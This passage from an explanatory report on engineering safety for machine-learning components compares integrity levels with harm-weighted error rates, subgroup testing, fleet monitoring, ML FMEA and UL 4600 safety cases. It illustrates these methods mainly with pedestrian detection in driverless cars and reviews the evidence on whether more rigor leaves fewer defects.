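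But a team can only weight a hazard it knows about. Suppose that 20 of the 98 routine errors are failures to detect people lying in the road, a case nobody on the team has thought of. The weighted total then counts these errors as 20 units of harm. If missing one of these people does as much harm as a night error, the correct figure is 2,000, as much as all the night errors together.

McDermid and Jia give a medical example of how a known hazard can guide work on a learned component. They rebuilt a published system that uses reinforcement learning to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A sudden large change in dose can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The system recommended such a change for 35% of patients, while doctors had made one for 2.6%.

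Knowing about the hazard also helped McDermid and Jia find the cause. The model had no information about how a new dose compared with the previous one, and its training did not penalize jumps. After they added that information and a penalty for jumps, the share of patients with a sudden change in dose fell to 7.87%. That is still three times the doctors' rate, and the comparison uses hospital records, not a trial on patients. Even so, nobody would have counted these jumps without knowing from clinical practice that they were dangerous.

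Many machine learning teams have little experience of hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, proposes using large language models to guide software engineers and data scientists through the process with only moderate effort. This might make hazard analysis more common, but *Safety* warns that no technique is guaranteed to find every hazard.

### Testing subgroups and collecting data for them

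A team can also report the error rate for each kind of scene or person. In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala points out that an overall accuracy of 95% on pedestrians does not apply to each age group or style of clothing.

Estimating a separate error rate for each subgroup requires enough images of that subgroup. With 20 errors in 200 night images, the 95% interval for the night error rate runs from about 6% to 15%. If retraining halved the true rate to 5%, the team would expect 10 errors in 200 images, with an interval from about 2% to 9%. The intervals overlap, so the team could not be sure that the detector had improved. With 2,000 independent night images, the intervals would be about 9% to 11% before retraining and 4% to 6% after. *Safety* recommends assembling extra test data of this kind for rare cases.

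No team can measure an error rate for every combination of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as "at night" or "in a dark coat", produce 1,024 subgroups, which leaves about ten images for each in a test set of 10,000. Madala suggests considering only the attributes that matter for the model's task. A hazard analysis helps to choose them, but it can also be wrong. He has found that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18% of US pedestrian deaths occur on freeways and highways. A team that makes this assumption will have no subgroup for those pedestrians, so it won't measure the model's error rate on them.

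Once a team knows which subgroups its model handles poorly, it can collect training data for them. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) recommends dividing the conditions of use into scenarios, analyzing the hazards of each, and collecting data to cover them all, with more attention to the riskier ones.

Targeted data collection can be very efficient. Suppose that the detector was trained on 100,000 images in the same proportions, 98,000 routine and 2,000 at night, and that quadrupling a group's data halves its error rate. Halving the routine error then takes 294,000 more images, while halving the night error takes 6,000. Per labeled image, the added night data removes 1,000 times as much harm as the added routine data. It also lowers the unweighted average ten times as much, so that average is less misleading when the team accounts for the number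 of images each improvement needs.

The team still has to find those 6,000 images. If one recorded image in 50 shows a pedestrian at night, somebody has to search 300,000 recorded images. Using the detector for the search would mainly find pedestrians it already detects, but the team most needs images of those it misses.

Dietterich also proposes a check that can show where examples are missing. For two neighboring training examples x₁ and x₂, the team compares the network's output f at every point between them with a straight line between its two outputs, and finds the largest gap:

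max |f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂))|, for α between 0 and 1

If a network sets a car's braking force at 80% for a pedestrian 10 meters away and 40% for one at 20 meters, a straight line between those points gives 60% at 15 meters. If the network's answer there is 5%, the team should look at that region and collect examples from it. The team doesn't need to estimate how often each distance occurs, but the examples must be right, since two wrong answers can also lie on a straight line. Dietterich cautions that the available methods for computing the gap between the network's answer and the line may not work on large networks.

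### Watching the fleet for surprises

After release, a company can learn from its cars which conditions cause trouble. Dietterich recommends counting near misses and anomalies, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Both can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone gets hurt, and a company with thousands of cars will see far more of them than crashes.

Engineers have to define a margin around each hazard before they can count near misses. Dietterich's example is a rule that a car must stay at least 2 meters from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, the car may record a separation of more than 2 meters and report no problem. To recognize this as a near miss, a program would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped, and Dietterich says AI still needs methods for that. Anomaly detection is more mature, but he notes that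 no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles, requires this kind of monitoring. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), companies must use safety performance indicators to keep checking that their safety case is valid. These indicators cover the assumptions in the safety case as well as the vehicle's behavior (Edge Case Research, 2020). Suppose a safety case assumes that a car encounters a pedestrian on a freeway once in 10,000 hours, but the fleet records 30 such encounters in 100,000 hours. The recorded rate is about three times the assumed one, so the company has a reason to collect more freeway images even if no car has hit anyone.

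Performance measured on a deployed fleet can direct effort very well, and companies can send a software update to every car once they have a fix. But these measurements come too late to guide the work done before the first car drives on its own. The fleet's count of freeway pedestrians also leaves out every one that the cars fail to detect.

### A failure analysis of the training process

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) offer a method that a team can use before it has any results. Most of them work at Torc, which develops self-driving trucks. They adapted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which manufacturers use to look for weak points in a production process. Engineers list what could go wrong at each step of the process, then rate how severe the effect would be, how often the failure is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect. They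 multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deal with the failures that have the highest numbers first.

Schmitt and colleagues treat the making of a model as the production process and divide it into eleven steps. The steps run from requesting and collecting data, through training and tuning, to deploying the model and studying how it performs in use. A template lists possible failures for each step together with accepted practices that may prevent them. Three of its entries could look like this, with ratings from 1 to 10 that are invented here:

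| Step | Possible failure | Suggested remedy | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | Images are out of date after a change of season | Specify season, weather and time of day | 8 | 6 | 5 | 240 |
| Validate the model | Test images derive from the training images | Collect a separate test set | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Deploy the model | No way to undo a bad update | Build in a return to the previous version | 7 | 2 | 2 | 28 |

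On these ratings, the team should spend its next month on the data rather than the update system. That is more specific guidance than any integrity level provides, and Schmitt and colleagues say one of the method's main benefits is that it identifies the steps that need the most attention. After a failure in the field, engineers can also check the template to see which step they neglected.

A known weakness of the priority number is that low ratings on the other two factors can offset a high severity. A failure rated 10 for severity and 2 on each of the other factors scores 40, while one rated 4 on all three scores 64. If the first could kill someone and the second is a nuisance, a team that follows the numbers will deal with the nuisance first, so sensible teams look at severity separately.

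Some of the paper's suggested remedies are also only loosely matched to the failures they are meant to address. For a poor choice of algorithm, it suggests tuning the algorithm's settings automatically, which won't help much if the algorithm is wrong for the task. For badly chosen input features, it suggests recording every transformation of the data, which makes the mistake easier to trace but doesn't prevent it. The advice to collect "diverse and representative" samples is sound, but it is too vague for a team to work out whether it needs 10,000 images or 10 million.

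A completed template is evidence that the team thought about each step. Schmitt and colleagues go further and say it can support a claim that the team developed the model with "the highest level of rigor". A template can't establish that level of rigor unless someone checks how well the team carried out the remedies. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that a worked example still has to demonstrate the method's benefits.

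A follow-up by Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), *The ML FMEA in Action*, illustrates the method with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyzes the hazards of the whole system. It also adds a step for producing the labels or rewards that the model learns from, and rewrites the rating criteria because the traditional ones were ambiguous for machine learning. Step Zero is an important correction, because a team can't rate the severity of a missing winter image without knowing what the car does when it fails to see someone in the snow.

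### Using a safety case to justify effort

UL 4600 instead uses the argument for safety to determine what work is necessary. Underwriters Laboratories published the standard on 1 April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* notes that the 281-page standard does not prescribe a technology or a test, and that assessors use it to judge the quality of a company's safety argument. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that it contains criteria for assessing a safety case but does not specify what the case must look like.

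A company that claims its car will not hit pedestrians at night has to argue that the detector finds them far enough away, that the planning software responds correctly and that the brakes stop the car in time. The evidence for the brakes may be a full ASIL D development record, while the evidence for the detector is a test with 20 errors in 200 images. Effort should then go to the detector, because more work on the brakes would do little to support the claim.

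The argument can also show how much data is enough, if there is a target. If the braking analysis allows the detector to miss at most one night pedestrian in 100, then by the formula for failure-free testing it must detect about 300 different pedestrians without a miss. If the analysis allows one in 1,000, the number rises to about 3,000. A development team can use these numbers when it asks for funding.

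Schmitt and colleagues list some of UL 4600's requirements for machine learning, including acceptable training data, reasonable robustness to variation in the data and evidence of suitable engineering rigor. They complain that this and other standards don't name the techniques that would satisfy such requirements. People must therefore judge what words like "acceptable" mean, much as they must under AMLAS. According to *Safety*, critics of safety cases worry that developers and assessors end up negotiating how much evidence is enough, and that assessors may look for confirmation instead of looking for missing hazards.

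UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of the standard, lists topics for a safety case to cover, and design teams are expected to add to them. It describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A list written by people who have seen many failures will include hazards that one team would overlook, such as pedestrians on a freeway, but a hazard that is new to everyone will be missing from both the list and the safety case.

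### What the levels still offer

Integrity levels also depend on a hazard analysis, so an unknown hazard can leave a function with too low a level. However, the work that a level requires applies to the whole component. An independent code reviewer may find a fault unrelated to any listed hazard, whereas a test with pedestrians at night measures only how well the detector handles them in those conditions.

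A level also lets managers compare different kinds of components, such as a detector and brake software. If one is at ASIL D and the other at ASIL A, the managers at least know which failure would be worse or harder to avoid. Errors per image cannot help them choose which component to improve, because the brake software processes no images.

An ASIL is harder to manipulate than a harm-weighted score, because a team that wants a lower ASIL has to defend its ratings against published classes. A team under pressure to release could set the weight for night errors at 4 instead of 100, and the harm-weighted score would then favor work on routine scenes. Companies that use such scores could add a similar safeguard by having someone outside the team approve the weights before testing starts.

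Integrity levels also have substantial disadvantages. Four grades have to cover every component in a car, so a team building a detector at ASIL D gets no guidance from the grade on whether to improve performance at night, in snow or around wheelchairs, or on how carefully to check labels. Suppose a labeler has a 1 in 50 chance of overlooking a pedestrian in a dark image. Two labelers working independently would both overlook the same pedestrian in about 1 of every 2,500 such images. The ASIL doesn't help the team decide whether that improvement is worth the cost of a second labeler.

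McDermid and Jia argue that researchers have proposed several techniques for achieving many of the desirable properties of a learned model, but nobody can rank the techniques by how much risk they remove. Without a ranking, a standards body cannot assign the weaker techniques to SIL 1 and the stronger ones to SIL 4. McDermid and Jia think levels may still work for the ordinary code around a model, where developers can follow coding rules and use static analysis (automated checking of code without running it). They leave open whether levels will work for the model itself.

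Any scheme of required work can also become a compliance exercise. *Safety* describes developers who do a perfunctory hazard analysis, filling its tables with hazards they have already dealt with. This may protect them from liability but contributes little to safety. The risk applies equally to integrity levels, a machine learning FMEA and a list of subgroups. A measured error rate on a separate test set is harder to fake with paperwork.

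### Whether more rigor leaves fewer defects

Knowing what each level costs and how many more defects it removes would help in using levels to direct money, but there is surprisingly little evidence on either question. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015) that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "working" would mean. They also report on a workshop that discussed practicable ways to find out.

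One of the few comparisons between levels comes from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the SPARK programming language, reports on a static analysis of the aircraft's software. The analysts found no statistically significant difference in error rates between DAL A and DAL B code. They also found serious errors in code already certified at DAL A. The programming language mattered far more, as SPARK code had a tenth of the errors of ordinary Ada code, which had a tenth of the errors of C.

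Daniels (2019) disputes the conclusion about levels in a mailing-list post, *Thorough Test Suite?*. He led one of the teams that did the analysis, in about 1996, and says most of the software they examined had not yet been through the verification that DO-178B requires. The anomaly counts included everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. The worst program had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. A single contractor had written it for a supplier with no experience of safety-critical software. The certification representative rejected it, and another company supplied a replacement.

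If Daniels is right, the comparison is almost no evidence of what DAL A verification achieves, because most of the code had not yet undergone it. Praxis, which had a product to sell, says the analysis followed certification, which contradicts Daniels on the most important point. The analysts also left out software below DAL B to save money, so even a perfect comparison would have covered only the two strictest levels and could not have shown whether rigorous development is better than ordinary development.

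*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) proposes an affordable experiment that would give some idea of what each level adds. One team would verify an existing open-source program to DAL D. A second team would verify the same program to DAL C, then add the work for B and A. The researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. The experiment would not measure how many mistakes rigorous developers avoid making, because the program would already exist. With only one team on each side, a difference in results could also reflect the people more than the level.

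The evidence is better for individual techniques. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) put detailed effort and defect records from 35 industrial projects into a planning model and compared results with and without static analysis. Each tool found and removed defects at a higher rate than the alternatives, and using the tools lowered both the final number of defects per line and the total effort. The comparison relies on a model, not a controlled trial, and teams that log their work so carefully may be unusual. Still, it shows that more rigor can reduce total effort when it catches mistakes early.

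Published cost figures come mostly from companies with something to sell. Synopsys, which sold a static analysis tool, put the typical cost of certification under the aviation guidance at $25 to $100 per line of code, and said that scrutiny of the most critical code can double it. For 100,000 lines, that is $2.5 million to $10 million before any doubling. Praxis quotes Lockheed as saying that the C-130J's formal testing cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. A study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, says more cautiously that compliance is generally expensive and that the resulting software has an excellent record in service. None of these figures is enough to calculate how many defects an extra million dollars removes at each level.

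Developers could produce some of the missing evidence for learned components themselves, because these components make errors often enough to count. A team could have a second person check the labels on half of its training images, train one detector on each half, and compare the two on the same 2,000 night images. If the night error rate fell from 10% to 8%, the difference would probably not be due to chance, but the team should repeat the training several times because each run produces a different model. Standards bodies could use results like these to write tables for machine learning that set out which methods belong at which level.
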